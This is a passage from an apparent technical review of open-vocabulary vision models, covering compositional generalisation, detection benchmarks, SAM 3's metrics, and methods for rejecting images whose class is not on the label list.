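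Gu and colleagues got a cleaner figure from a smaller experiment in the same paper. They trained a larger CLIP model on TreeOfLife-10M, from which the rare species had been removed, mixed with some ordinary web pictures. Accuracy on the rare species rose from 35.2% to 47.2%. This 12-point gain is about twice the original BioCLIP's, which suggests that a larger model may transfer more from known species to new ones, though the two experiments also started from different versions of CLIP.

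### Leaving out a combination

Researchers can also leave out a combination while keeping its parts in the training data. A model generalises compositionally if it recognises the missing combination after seeing each part in other combinations. For example, a model trained on images of wet dogs and dry horses would need to recognise a wet horse.

*Learning to Compose Soft Prompts for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2022) sets out the standard test for pairs of an attribute and an object. Suppose three attributes and three objects make nine possible pairs, and a model trains on five of them and is tested on two others. The closed-world version allows only those seven pairs as answers, while the open-world version allows all nine. With longer lists of attributes and objects, the open-world answers may include nonsense such as "ripe horse". The paper's method learns a list of numbers for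 each attribute and each object from the training pairs, then combines them in new ways in the prompt "a photo of [attribute] [object]". It starts from a pretrained CLIP, so an "unseen" pair such as "wet horse" is left out only of this later tuning and may have been common in CLIP's web training data.

Wiedemer and colleagues came closer to testing true absence with retrieval tests in which CLIP did well on object combinations missing from its pretraining data. The link they found between performance and the frequency of the individual objects also held for models trained on synthetic pictures, for which more of the test combinations were new. But these combinations were pairs of objects, such as a dog and a bicycle, which a model can recognise separately. An attribute changes the appearance of the object itself, so success with pairs of objects doesn't guarantee success with an attribute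 and an object, such as a wet horse.

Kempf and colleagues withheld combinations of a class and a style, such as sketches of lions. They trained CLIP models from scratch, so no earlier stage of training could have included the missing pictures. None of the 15 tested classes was new to the models, which had trained on photographs of all of them and, in the more varied mixtures, on pictures in other styles too. Adding sketches of other classes that the models could choose as answers slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of the tested classes, while adding sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%.

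The same experiment with four other styles gave very different results. Accuracies are in percent, with 345 classes as possible answers.

| Tested style | Almost only photographs | Other styles added | Tested style added, but only for other classes | Tested style added for the tested classes too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 20.3 | 27.4 | 27.6 | 36.6 |
| Paintings | 34.1 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 41.8 |
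| Infographics | 11.8 | 13.6 | 12.7 | 18.8 |
| Doodles | 0.8 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 51.5 |

Kempf and colleagues found that varied training data helped considerably with clip art, slightly with infographics and not at all with paintings. Adding examples of the exact combination of category and style helped in every case, and for most styles accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added.

Training on a larger web collection, CC12M, slightly reversed the order for sketches. Accuracy was 51.2% without added sketches and 51.7% with sketches of other classes. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to the many sketches already in CC12M, so the style was never really absent from that version of the experiment.

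The clearest failure was on doodles. One model was trained on doodles of 330 classes and on 15 other classes shown only in other styles. It recognised 50.7% of new doodles from the 330 classes, but only 1.7% of doodles from the other 15. It failed to combine what it had learned about doodles with what it had learned about those 15 classes.

Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions had encouraged the model to keep doodles apart from other pictures, because half of them named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion". When they replaced these captions with neutral ones, the embeddings of doodles moved closer to those of other styles, but accuracy on the 15 classes fell to 0.7%. They then compared the network's intermediate layers and found that doodles of a class shared fewer important neurons with other pictures of that class than the other styles shared with one another. The model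 seems to have processed doodles largely separately. If so, what it had learned about lions from photographs and paintings would have helped it little in recognising a doodle of one.

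## How well do detectors find categories they had no annotations for?

Most of the models described so far name a whole picture, or a region that somebody has already marked. An object detector has to find the objects itself, draw a box around each one and label it. A segmentation model marks the exact pixels each object covers, called its mask. Training data for both tasks is expensive because somebody has to draw the boxes or masks. Open-vocabulary detection therefore aims to find categories that had no boxes in training, such as zebras when the training boxes covered only other animals.

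### Scoring boxes

A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of area 100 that share an area of 80 cover 120 in total, so their IoU is 80/120, or 0.67.

Average precision (AP) is calculated by ranking the boxes predicted for a category by confidence, then averaging the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) at each newly found object. Suppose the test pictures contain two zebras, and the detector's three "zebra" boxes, from most to least confident, are right, wrong and right. Precision is 1/1 at the first zebra and 2/3 at the second, so the AP is about 83%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP over all categories, although many papers call this AP too. AP50 requires an IoU of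 only 0.5, while the usual, stricter version averages the results for IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

### Why new objects look like background

A typical open-vocabulary detector works in three steps:

1. A region proposal network suggests boxes that probably contain an object of some kind.
2. An image encoder, often CLIP's, computes an embedding for each box.
3. The detector compares each embedding with the text embeddings of the names on the user's list, usually by cosine similarity.

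Adding "zebra" to a detector's list of categories requires only a new text embedding. But the detector has trained on boxes for a limited set of categories, called base classes, and it treats everything outside those boxes as background. If a training picture shows a zebra behind a horse and only the horse has a box, the detector learns to give the zebra a low score. Hong, Kim and Lee (2026) identify this in *ProCal* as the reason detectors often miss novel classes, the ones without training boxes.

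Zhang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Refine, and Detect*, describe a second problem. Training only has to separate the base classes from one another, so they spread out in the embedding space and cover the regions where similar novel classes fall. Detectors therefore confuse knives, a novel class in one common test, with forks and spoons, which are base classes. This is the detection version of the bias towards seen classes in generalised zero-shot learning.

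To address this, they reserve separate regions of the embedding space for base classes, novel classes and background. One of their experiments supports the explanation based on background. When they also trained the detector to push novel classes away from the background, AP50 on novel classes fell from 47.4% to 45.6%, apparently because the "background" included unlabelled novel objects.

Hong and colleagues instead adjust the scores after training. They use CLIP to measure whether each proposed box looks more like an object or like "a photo of a background", then raise or lower the scores for novel classes accordingly. Adding this step to CLIPSelf, a strong detector from 2024, raised AP50 on COCO's novel classes from 44.5% to 45.7% but lowered it on base classes from 64.2% to 63.4%. The method can only rescore boxes that the detector proposed, so it can't recover objects missed at the proposal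 step.

### What "novel" means in each benchmark

The standard tests withhold quite different things:

| Test | What the detector has not trained on | What it may have trained on |
|---|---|---|
| COCO split | Boxes for 17 of 65 classes | Captions and web pictures of those 17 classes |
| LVIS split | Boxes for 337 rare categories out of 1,203 | Captions and web pictures of the rare categories |
| Zero-shot LVIS or COCO | The dataset's own annotations | Boxes for the same categories in other datasets |
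| ODinW-13 | The annotations of 13 small datasets | Boxes for many of the same categories elsewhere |

In the COCO and LVIS splits, "novel" means only that the training data had no boxes for the class. The classes can be everyday objects, and COCO's 17 include knives and scissors. CLIP had very probably trained on captioned pictures of both, and some methods also search captions for likely examples of the novel classes. Zhang and colleagues go further, using the names of the novel classes in training, as the usual rules allow. They have a language model describe each class and an image generator draw it, then train the detector on the images. Without this step the score fell by only 1.2 points, but a detector trained this way has seen synthetic examples of the novel classes before it is tested on them.

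Detectors have improved substantially on the COCO split. Zhang and colleagues report that the system that introduced the split in 2021 scored an AP50 of 17.5% on novel classes and 41.0% on base classes, while their own scores 47.4% and 63.3%. The remaining gap of 16 points between base and novel classes is a rough measure of how much box annotations help, though some of it may be because the two groups of classes differ in difficulty.

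Zero-shot LVIS tests a detector on a dataset it wasn't trained on, though most of the categories aren't new to it. This is zero-shot transfer, as with CLIP on ImageNet. *VL-DINO* (2026) reports an AP of 41.8% on LVIS's rare categories in this setting. That figure isn't comparable with results on the LVIS split, where the detector trains on boxes for the base classes only. Some results don't meet even the looser requirement that the dataset be new to the detector. *Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Object Detection through Multi-Level Fine-Grained Visual-Language Alignment* (2026) points out that two well-known detectors with high "zero-shot" scores on COCO, including a large version of Grounding DINO, had COCO in their pretraining data.

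ODinW ("object detection in the wild") is a collection of small datasets made for practical purposes, such as finding potholes, packages or fish in an aquarium. Its images vary much more than COCO's, but most of its labels are everyday words.

### SAM 3

In November 2025, Meta released SAM 3, a model that takes a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and outlines every matching object in a picture or video. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (*SAM 3*, 2025) trained it on 5.2 million images labelled with 4 million distinct noun phrases. They added a synthetic set with another 38 million phrases, for which AI models had produced and checked all the labels. SAM 3's image and text encoders came from Perception Encoder, so they had already been trained on captioned pictures.

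SAM 3 reached a zero-shot mask AP of 48.8% on LVIS, compared with 38.5% for the previous best, DINO-X. (APE, an older model trained partly on LVIS, scored 53.0%.) SAM 3's result is weak evidence about new categories. LVIS has about 1,200 categories and SAM 3 was trained on 4 million phrases, so its training data probably included masks for nearly every LVIS category. Most of the ten-point gain also seems to come from more accurate outlines rather than from recognising more objects, because SAM 3's lead over DINO-X is much smaller for boxes (53.6% against 52.4%).

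Carion and colleagues also built a much larger benchmark, SA-Co, with 207,000 distinct phrases. AP is a poor measure for so many labels, because most of them occur only once in the test. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can have a high AP without offering users a sensible threshold. They therefore count only predictions with a confidence above 0.5 and multiply two measures:

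cgF1 = 100 × presence score × outline score

The presence score measures how well the model decides whether the phrase applies to anything in the picture. It is the correlation between the model's yes-or-no decisions and the truth, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The outline score covers only phrases that do apply. It is twice the number of correct masks, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the number of wrong masks and the number of missed objects. A model that correctly outlines three of four horses and adds one wrong mask scores 6 ÷ (6 + 1 + 1), or 0.75.

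The presence score matters because the phrase doesn't apply in 84% of the picture-phrase pairs in SA-Co/Gold, the most carefully annotated part of the benchmark. Many of these phrases were deliberately chosen to be close to something in the picture, so a picture of a Siamese cat might come with the phrase "tabby cat". The table gives results on Gold, with outline scores in percent. The combined scores are averages over seven subsets, so they differ slightly from the product of the other two columns.

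| System | Presence score | Outline score | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (small version) | 0.15 | 16.2 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 46.1 | 13.0 |
| OWLv2 (partly trained on LVIS) | 0.57 | 42.0 | 24.6 |
| SAM 3 | 0.82 | 66.1 | 54.1 |
| People | 0.94 | 77.0 | 72.8 |

SAM 3 scores more than twice as high as the best earlier system and 74% as high as people. It falls short of people by about the same proportion on both measures. The comparison with the other systems isn't quite even, because only SAM 3 was trained on data from the same annotation process as the benchmark.

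The human figure measures agreement between annotators. It is a generous estimate, because three people annotated each phrase and Carion and colleagues used the two annotations that agreed best. On the phrases with three annotations, agreement was 76.2 for the best pair and 55.5 for a random pair. People evidently disagree a lot about which objects a phrase covers and where those objects' edges are. SAM 3's score is similarly generous, because its masks were scored against whichever of the three annotations gave the best result.

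Only 7% of the phrases in Gold were missing from SAM 3's main training sets, and that figure excludes the synthetic set and the captions used to pretrain the encoders. A new phrase can also describe a familiar object, such as "long yellow vehicle" for a school bus. In another part of the benchmark, SA-Co/Bronze, 57% of the phrases were missing from the main training sets, and SAM 3 scored lower, at 42.6. But Bronze also uses different kinds of images, such as drone footage and wildlife camera shots, so the lower score can't be attributed to new phrases alone.

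### Deciding whether the object is there at all

SAM 3 predicts separately whether the phrase applies to anything in the picture. Deciding whether a picture contains a zebra may require looking at the whole scene, while outlining one depends on local detail, and Carion and colleagues found that asking the same part of the network to do both was counterproductive. They multiply the two predictions:

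score for a region = probability that the concept is in the picture × probability that this region matches, if it is

Suppose a picture shows only horses and the prompt is "zebra". One horse might be the best candidate, with a match probability of 0.9. If the probability that the picture contains any zebra is 0.1, the final score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so SAM 3 outlines nothing.

In shorter training runs, this change raised the presence score from 0.77 to 0.82 and lowered the outline score from 65.4% to 63.4%, for a net gain of 1.5 points in cgF1. The training data mattered far more. Adding 30 misleading phrases per picture, chosen because an earlier version of SAM 3 had wrongly found a match for them, raised the presence score from 0.44 to 0.68 and cgF1 from 28.3 to 43.0. The outline score hardly changed, so the phrases mainly improved the model's ability to recognise when a picture contained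 nothing to outline.

The finished model's presence prediction can still be improved. When Carion and colleagues replaced it with one from a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama 3.2, cgF1 rose from 54.0 to 61.2. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that a low presence score can suppress the detection of objects that part of the network has located, such as camouflaged animals. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) found that SAM 3 also makes the opposite error, accepting some misleading prompts.

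A model can therefore lead on one half of the metric without leading on the other. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) reports the best outline score on SA-Co/Gold for Vision Banana, a model built on an image generator. This is an advance in segmentation, but the outline score leaves out every phrase that doesn't apply to the picture, and those phrases make up most of the benchmark.

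### From everyday labels to specialist ones

Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, assembled a harder test from 100 datasets with 564 classes in total. They took the datasets from Roboflow Universe, a website where people share datasets for practical computer vision. ODinW-13 draws on the same site, but for Roboflow100-VL they removed datasets with common classes and looked for labels that a model would have trouble interpreting, such as scientific names, acronyms and words with a special meaning in context.

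Grounding DINO's mAP was 49.2% on ODinW-13 but about 16% on Roboflow100-VL. It averaged 2.1% on Roboflow100-VL's medical datasets and 0.4% on those in a smaller, 20-dataset version of the benchmark. SAM 3 later did much better than Grounding DINO on ODinW-13 but no better on Roboflow100-VL. The table combines results from Robicheaux and colleagues and from Carion and colleagues, in percent. The last two columns show SAM 3 after fine-tuning on each dataset, with ten examples per class and with all the training data respectively.

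| Test | Grounding DINO, zero-shot | SAM 3, zero-shot | SAM 3, ten examples | SAM 3, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODinW-13 | 49.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 | 75.8 |
| Roboflow100-VL | 15.7 | 15.2 | 36.5 | 61.6 |
| – plants and animals | 28.2 | 23.9 | 39.6 | 60.1 |
| – aerial | 21.8 | 24.0 | 35.4 | 56.9 |
| – documents | 7.9 | 12.9 | 35.8 | 64.2 |
| – industrial | 10.3 | 9.0 | 40.4 | 68.4 |
| – medical | 2.1 | 2.6 | 25.7 | 52.5 |

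Even after training on the full Roboflow100-VL training set, SAM 3 reaches only 61.6%, so part of the drop from ODinW-13 comes from harder images or less consistent annotations. But the zero-shot score falls by a factor of four, while the fully trained score falls by less than a fifth. Most of the zero-shot drop must therefore come from what the models lack before they train on the new labels.

### Prompting only with the classes that are present

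A detector's score also depends on which labels the tester supplies for each picture. In ordinary detection, the model gets the dataset's whole list. Robicheaux and colleagues found that the published ODinW result for Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that handles pictures and text, came from a different procedure in which the model got only the classes that were actually in each picture. They retested Qwen2.5-VL with the whole list and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro both ways. The table shows the results on ODinW-13, with the published figure for Qwen2.5-VL in the last column:

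| Model | All classes as prompts (mAP, %) | Only the classes present (mAP, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 30.9 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7 | 41.9 |

Suppose the list is horse, cow and dog and the picture shows two horses. With the whole list, the model may draw a "cow" box around one of them, which counts as a false detection. It can't make that mistake if the only prompt is "horse". That prompt in effect gives away what is in the picture, so the higher figure measures how well the model finds objects known to be there. A robot or a wildlife camera wouldn't normally have that information.

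SAM 3 gains much less from a similar restriction. Its AP on ODinW-13 rose from 61.1% to 63.1% when Carion and colleagues scored it only on pictures that contained the prompted object. One likely reason is that it was trained on misleading phrases. Another is that SAM 3 gives every detection a confidence score, so a doubtful box can rank below the correct ones and barely lower the AP. Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini often gave no such scores, and in those cases Robicheaux and colleagues had to treat every box as equally certain.

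### Failing to recognise the object or failing to understand the label

A detector may score near zero on a specialist dataset either because it cannot distinguish the object from its surroundings, or because it can but has not learned what the label refers to. Roboflow100-VL includes labels such as "DIP" and "MCP", which are abbreviations for finger joints, and "block" and "set", which are volleyball actions. A person who had never played volleyball might also fail on "set", even if they could see the action clearly.

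The clearest example of the second cause comes from eye images. *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts* (2026) tested SAM 3 with words and with visual prompts, which mark the target's position in the image. SAM 3 produced no segmentation when given the words "iris" and "sclera" (the white of the eye). With visual prompts it could outline both, and it outlined the sclera more accurately than its predecessor, SAM 2. SAM 3 could follow the edges of the sclera but didn't connect them with the word. But because a visual prompt supplies the location, success with one doesn't prove that SAM 3 could have found the sclera unaided.

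Carion and colleagues ran into the same problem while collecting training data. When SAM 3 failed on a phrase such as "Zanclus cornutus", the scientific name of a reef fish, they prompted it with a broader everyday term to get a first set of masks. Parashar and colleagues had found a similar effect in CLIP in their experiments with synonyms.

Some labels can't be understood from the picture alone. *WasteBench* (2026) tested detectors on rubbish in several settings, including conveyor belts in sorting plants. YOLOE, an open-vocabulary detector, had an average AP50 of only 0.5% when prompted with the literal labels of the benchmark's classification scheme. The benchmark's other zero-shot tests used concrete nouns. *WasteBench* suggests that sorting plants are especially difficult because an object on the belt, such as a bottle, is waste only by context and would not be waste on a kitchen table.

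Robicheaux and colleagues added written instructions that described each class, which should have solved the problem if obscure labels were its only cause. Qwen2.5-VL improved from 5.4% to 7.4%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 13.3% to 6.1%. The team suggests that these models had trained on rigid prompts for detection and couldn't make good use of the extra text. If so, the experiment is a poor test of whether the labels were to blame.

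*DetPO* (2026) obtained better results by searching automatically for effective prompts, using ten labelled examples per class. On the 20-dataset version of the benchmark, general models with these prompts did better than zero-shot specialist detectors, although most of the general models had done worse with ordinary prompts. The search changes only the prompt, so the models must already have been able to recognise some of the objects they missed before. However, these results are not zero-shot, because the examples show what each label means.

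Fine-tuning results are harder to interpret because fine-tuning can teach a model both what an object looks like and what its label refers to. Ten examples per class raised SAM 3's score on industrial datasets from 9.0% to 40.4%. Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that the network could already distinguish many of the objects. The best entry in a 2025 competition on the 20-dataset version reached 50.1% with ten examples per class, compared with 33.3% for a fine-tuned Grounding DINO.

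Detectors can succeed on unfamiliar imagery when the label is familiar. Without fine-tuning, SAM 3 scored 61.2% on the ODinW-13 dataset of thermal images of dogs and people, about the same as its average over all 13 datasets. Carion and colleagues nevertheless list thermal images among its weaknesses, along with medical terms and types of aircraft, particularly when an unusual kind of image is combined with a specialised concept. Medical datasets often combine the two. They remained SAM 3's weakest group on Roboflow100-VL after fine-tuning, at 25.7% with ten examples per class and 52.5% with all the training data, so obscure labels can't be the only reason it scored 2.6% on them without fine-tuning.

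## Can an open-vocabulary model tell when none of its labels fits?

An open-vocabulary model can answer only with the labels in its query set. If "zebra" isn't among them, CLIP will give a zebra some other label, even if it trained on many captioned images of zebras. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, therefore redefine open-set recognition so that a class is unknown if its name is missing from the query set, whether or not the model trained on it. The 2013 definition was based on the training classes instead.

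If a class counts as known when its name is on the model's label list, adding the word "zebra" makes zebras a known class without any training. By this definition, a model that correctly rejects a zebra hasn't shown that it can handle a category absent from its training, because its training data may have included zebras.

### Testing every picture twice

Miller and colleagues show the model each picture twice. The first time, the list of labels includes the true one, and they keep the correct answers. The second time, they remove the true label, so every answer is wrong, and they call these answers open-set errors. A good confidence score is high for the correct answers and low for the open-set errors. Because both steps use the same pictures, a model can't do well just by detecting differences between two collections of pictures.

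The table shows their results for the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. For each classifier, it gives the result for whichever of up to three confidence scores performed best, and the precision when every answer is accepted. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct rather than open-set errors.

| Classifier | Correct answers | Precision, accepting everything (%) | Precision, keeping 95% of correct answers (%) | Correct answers kept at 95% precision (%) |
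|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 31,023 | 38.3 | 46.2 | 3.4 |
| CoCa | 31,725 | 38.8 | 46.8 | 3.5 |
| ALIGN | 32,618 | 39.5 | 48.1 | 8.6 |
| SigLIP | 37,851 | 43.1 | 52.1 | 2.2 |
| ImageBind | 38,405 | 43.4 | 56.3 | 5.6 |
| LanguageBind | 39,243 | 44.0 | 58.4 | 11.1 |

CLIP's threshold raises precision by only 8 points over using no threshold. It still accepts about 69% of the open-set errors, and LanguageBind's accepts about 53%. A user who needs 95% precision would have to discard nearly 90% of LanguageBind's correct answers and an even larger share of the other models'.

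These precision figures depend heavily on the test's design, in which half the trials have no right answer. With 5,000 such trials for every 50,000 ordinary ones, the same CLIP threshold would give a precision of about 90%. That figure, like those in the table, excludes the 18,977 pictures that CLIP misclassified with the full list.

Many of the unknown classes are also very close to known ones. Deleting one dog breed from the label list still leaves ImageNet's other breeds. If the deleted label is "sunglass", the answer "sunglasses" counts as an error, though few users would object.

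Miller and colleagues also compared open-set errors with ordinary mistakes, which the classifiers made when the right label was available. At 95% precision, CLIP keeps 30.0% of its correct answers when the errors are ordinary mistakes but only 3.4% when they are open-set errors. Miller and colleagues suggest that a greater share of open-set errors may be overconfident, but the gap also arises because there are 2.6 times as many of them. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the number of errors, is almost the same for both, at 79.7% for open-set errors and 80.7% for ordinary mistakes, so overall CLIP's confidence separates correct answers from either kind of error about equally well.

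### Boxes around objects that aren't on the list

To test detectors, Miller and colleagues took 4,952 COCO pictures and deleted the labels of all the annotated objects in each one. Seven open-vocabulary detectors then produced between 113,000 and 1.5 million wrong boxes. These totals make the detectors look worse than they are, because even the least confident boxes were counted. Two detectors produced exactly 300 boxes per picture and two others exactly 100, so their totals probably reflect a fixed limit on the number of boxes. Miller and colleagues warn against judging a detector by the count alone.

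With the threshold set to keep 95% of correct boxes, the best detector's precision was 21.9%. At 95% precision, the best detector kept 48.5% of its correct boxes, a much larger share than any of the classifiers kept. Classifiers give some open-set errors very high confidence, while detectors give many correct boxes low confidence.

More accurate classifiers were also better at rejection, as Vaze and colleagues had found for ordinary classifiers. The detectors did not show this pattern. ViLD had the highest mAP of the seven but the worst area under the precision-recall curve. A year later, SAM 3 introduced a separate prediction of whether a phrase applies to a picture, which addresses the same problem for one phrase at a time.

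### Why a longer list doesn't solve the problem

A query set containing every noun in the dictionary would leave out hardly any classes. Miller and colleagues tested a smaller expansion by adding WordNet nouns that were related to ImageNet's classes, though not their closest relatives. As the list grew, the classifiers became less accurate and worse at rejecting pictures whose label was missing. Each new label is another possible wrong answer for pictures the model used to classify correctly.

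They also added negative labels, meant only to match unknown pictures. If one of these matched a picture best, the system rejected the picture. Some negative labels were random strings such as "braxl", and others were random embeddings with no text behind them. The table again gives precision at a threshold that keeps 95% of the remaining correct answers.

| Classifier and negative labels | Open-set errors | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) |
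|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, none | 50,000 | 62.1 | 46.2 |
| CLIP, 2,500 random strings | 35,092 | 57.3 | 49.8 |
| ImageBind, none | 50,000 | 76.8 | 52.8 |
| ImageBind, 2,500 random strings | 22,872 | 68.4 | 66.1 |
| SigLIP, none | 50,000 | 75.7 | 52.1 |
| SigLIP, 2,500 random embeddings | 2,258 | 21.1 | 83.9 |

Meaningless strings removed more than half of ImageBind's open-set errors, but also about 4,200 correct answers. They removed 83.9% of SigLIP's open-set errors, but also nearly three-quarters of its correct answers. With CLIP, the strings mostly removed errors that already had low confidence, which a threshold could have caught.

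### Maximum concept matching

The usual baseline for this task is older than Miller and colleagues' study. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, had already defined unknown classes by the task's list of labels instead of the pretraining data. Their method, maximum concept matching (MCM), applies the softmax baseline from ordinary classifiers to CLIP's cosine similarities:

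MCM score = e^(highest similarity ÷ τ) ÷ sum over all labels of e^(similarity ÷ τ)

The temperature τ is normally 1, about a hundred times the value CLIP uses for classification. Here are three invented photographs with horse, cow and dog as the only labels:

| Photograph | Horse | Cow | Dog | MCM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred horse | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 35.4% |
| Zebra | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 34.7% |
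| Teapot | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 33.7% |

All the scores are close to a third, but only their order matters. The blurred horse and the teapot have the same highest similarity, so that number alone can't separate them. MCM can separate them, because "horse" stands out from the other labels for the blurred horse but not for the teapot. It separates the zebra from the horse less clearly, because "horse" stands out for the zebra too.

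Skipping softmax improved rejection in the ordinary classifiers that Vaze and colleagues tested, but it worsened rejection in CLIP. When Ming and colleagues used the highest similarity without softmax, the false-positive rate on ImageNet (the share of unknown pictures accepted when 95% of known pictures are accepted) rose from 42.7% to 69.1%. They explain that CLIP's training leaves an unknown picture about equally similar to all the labels, so the top label's lead over the others is more informative than its similarity alone. Miller and colleagues also found that CLIP did better with softmax, with an AUROC of 79.7% compared with 72.2% without it.

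MCM works very well when the unknown pictures are nothing like the known classes. With car models as the known classes and plants, scenes and textures as the unknown ones, its false-positive rate was 0.08%. Ming and colleagues also ran a test they considered hard, with ten known ImageNet classes and 20 similar unknown ones, such as dogs and wolves. The rate was only 5.0%, but ten labels leave little room for confusion. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a rate of 60.0% for MCM with 100 known classes and ten unknown ones.

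Researchers call such methods "zero-shot" in yet another sense. Miyai and colleagues explain in their survey that the term means using no images of the known classes, so a method trained on some other dataset can still count as zero-shot.

### Negative labels from a dictionary

Jiang and colleagues improved on MCM with real words as negative labels. Their method, NegLabel, has three steps:

1. Take tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet and measure how similar each one's text embedding is to those of the known labels.
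2. Keep the 10,000 words least similar to the known labels.
3. Score each picture by the share of its total similarity that goes to the known labels.

The score is:

NegLabel score = sum over known labels of e^(similarity ÷ 0.01) ÷ sum over known and negative labels of e^(similarity ÷ 0.01)

They also split the negative labels into 100 groups and average the scores, which limits the effect of any one misleading word. The negative labels affect only the decision to reject, so an accepted picture gets the same label it would get without them. The score adds up all the known labels, so confusing a husky with a malamute does not lower it if both are known.

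If "teapot" is a negative label and has a similarity of 0.29 to the teapot photograph, the share going to horse, cow and dog is only 1%, and the system rejects the picture. But if the zebra photograph has a similarity of 0.12 to "teapot", the known labels get over 99.9% and the system accepts it as a horse. Adding "zebra" as a negative label, with a similarity of 0.28, would cut that share to 5%, but the second step tends to leave out words like "zebra" because they are too similar to "horse".

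In the standard ImageNet test, where the unknown pictures show plants, scenes and textures, NegLabel reduced the average false-positive rate from MCM's 43.9% to 25.4%. On plants alone it was 1.9%. Here too, a longer list eventually did harm:

| Number of negative labels | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.1 |
| 10,000 | 25.4 |
| 20,000 | 26.6 |
| 50,000 | 31.7 |

As the list of negative labels grows, it takes in words closer to the known classes, and some of these match pictures of known classes. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) reports examples from a later version of the method. A daisy matched the negative label "african daisy" better than "daisy", a beach matched "costa rica", and a picture of a bee on a flower matched the flower's name. NegRefine uses a language model to remove proper nouns and subtypes of known classes from the list. It also tests combined labels.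 For the bee picture, "bee and tickseed sunflower" scored higher than the flower's name alone, which is evidence that a bee is present.

Ansari and colleagues compared several methods on far and near unknowns, all with the same version of CLIP. The near unknowns come from NINCO, a dataset from *In or Out?* whose images were checked by hand to exclude ImageNet's classes. One of the methods, CLIPN, adds a text encoder trained on negated prompts such as "not containing a horse". The table shows false-positive rates in percent.

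| Method | Plants (far) | NINCO (nearer) |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.2 | 79.3 |
| CLIPN | 19.1 | 66.5 |
| NegLabel | 1.9 | 68.7 |
| NegRefine | 1.5 | 62.0 |

NegLabel almost eliminates errors on plants but still accepts more than two-thirds of NINCO images. Scores on the older tests are also unreliable because some of their "unknown" pictures actually show ImageNet classes, so a detector that correctly accepts them is marked wrong. In samples checked by hand, such pictures made up 59.5% of those from Places and 25.6% of those from Textures.

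Newer methods change the list of negative labels while the system is running or apply negative labels to other tasks. In *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026), Tang, Liu and colleagues choose new negative labels in response to the test pictures, and report a 46% lower false-positive rate on ImageNet than strong methods with fixed lists. *NegAS* (2026) extends negative labels to object detectors. It gets candidate words from a language model, but it too keeps those least similar to the known classes.

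### Unknowns that people had mislabelled

The hardest test so far uses labelling errors in ImageNet itself. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,597 validation pictures that an earlier project could not match to any of the 1,000 categories. Annotators examined each one using reverse image search and a description from GPT-5.4. They kept 655 pictures that clearly showed something else, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". These pictures are close to the known classes because people had already mistaken them for one. They also come from the same collection as the known pictures, so a difference in photographic style is unlikely to help a model tell them apart.

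Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight vision-language models with different lists of negative labels. The table shows false-positive rates, in percent.

| Negative labels | Average of eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 71.8 |
| 5,000 distant words from WordNet | 74.6 | 68.9 |
| About 19,600 similar classes suggested by GPT | 58.6 | 51.3 |
| The true names of the 522 unknown classes | 13.8 | 6.0 |

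Using distant words as negative labels barely helped, as the zebra example suggests. Using 20 close relatives of each known class, generated by a language model, worked much better, though even the best open-vocabulary model accepted half of the unknown pictures. When the negative labels were the true names of the unknown classes, the best model accepted only 6%. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models' embeddings are good enough and that the negative labels limit performance.

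The first half of that conclusion is convincing for these pictures. The second may be too simple, because the list of true names is also about 38 times shorter than GPT's and contains nothing irrelevant. A list long enough to include the right names for any picture would also include many that match known pictures by mistake. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain if the 522 names were mixed into a list of that length. A developer also couldn't write the short list in advance without knowing which unknown classes would turn up.

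### Learning to predict mistakes

Another approach is to train a separate network to estimate whether the model's answer is wrong. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) leaves the vision-language model unchanged and gives a small network three inputs: the picture's embedding, the embedding of the chosen label, and a weighted average of all the label embeddings. The weights depend on the picture, so the average can reflect which other labels are plausible. The small network learns from examples in which the model was right or wrong.

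In one example from Lafon and colleagues, CLIP labels an American Eskimo dog "Siberian husky" with a high MCM score, while ViLU gives the answer low confidence. They report that ViLU predicts such mistakes consistently better than MCM on datasets ranging from ImageNet to LAION-400M. But the correct label was on the list in all of these cases. ViLU learns to recognise when CLIP has chosen wrongly between similar labels, and a zebra may look like a clear case of "horse" when "zebra" isn't available, so these results are weak evidence that ViLU can detect a missing label. ViLU also needs examples with known answers, which MCM and NegLabel don't.

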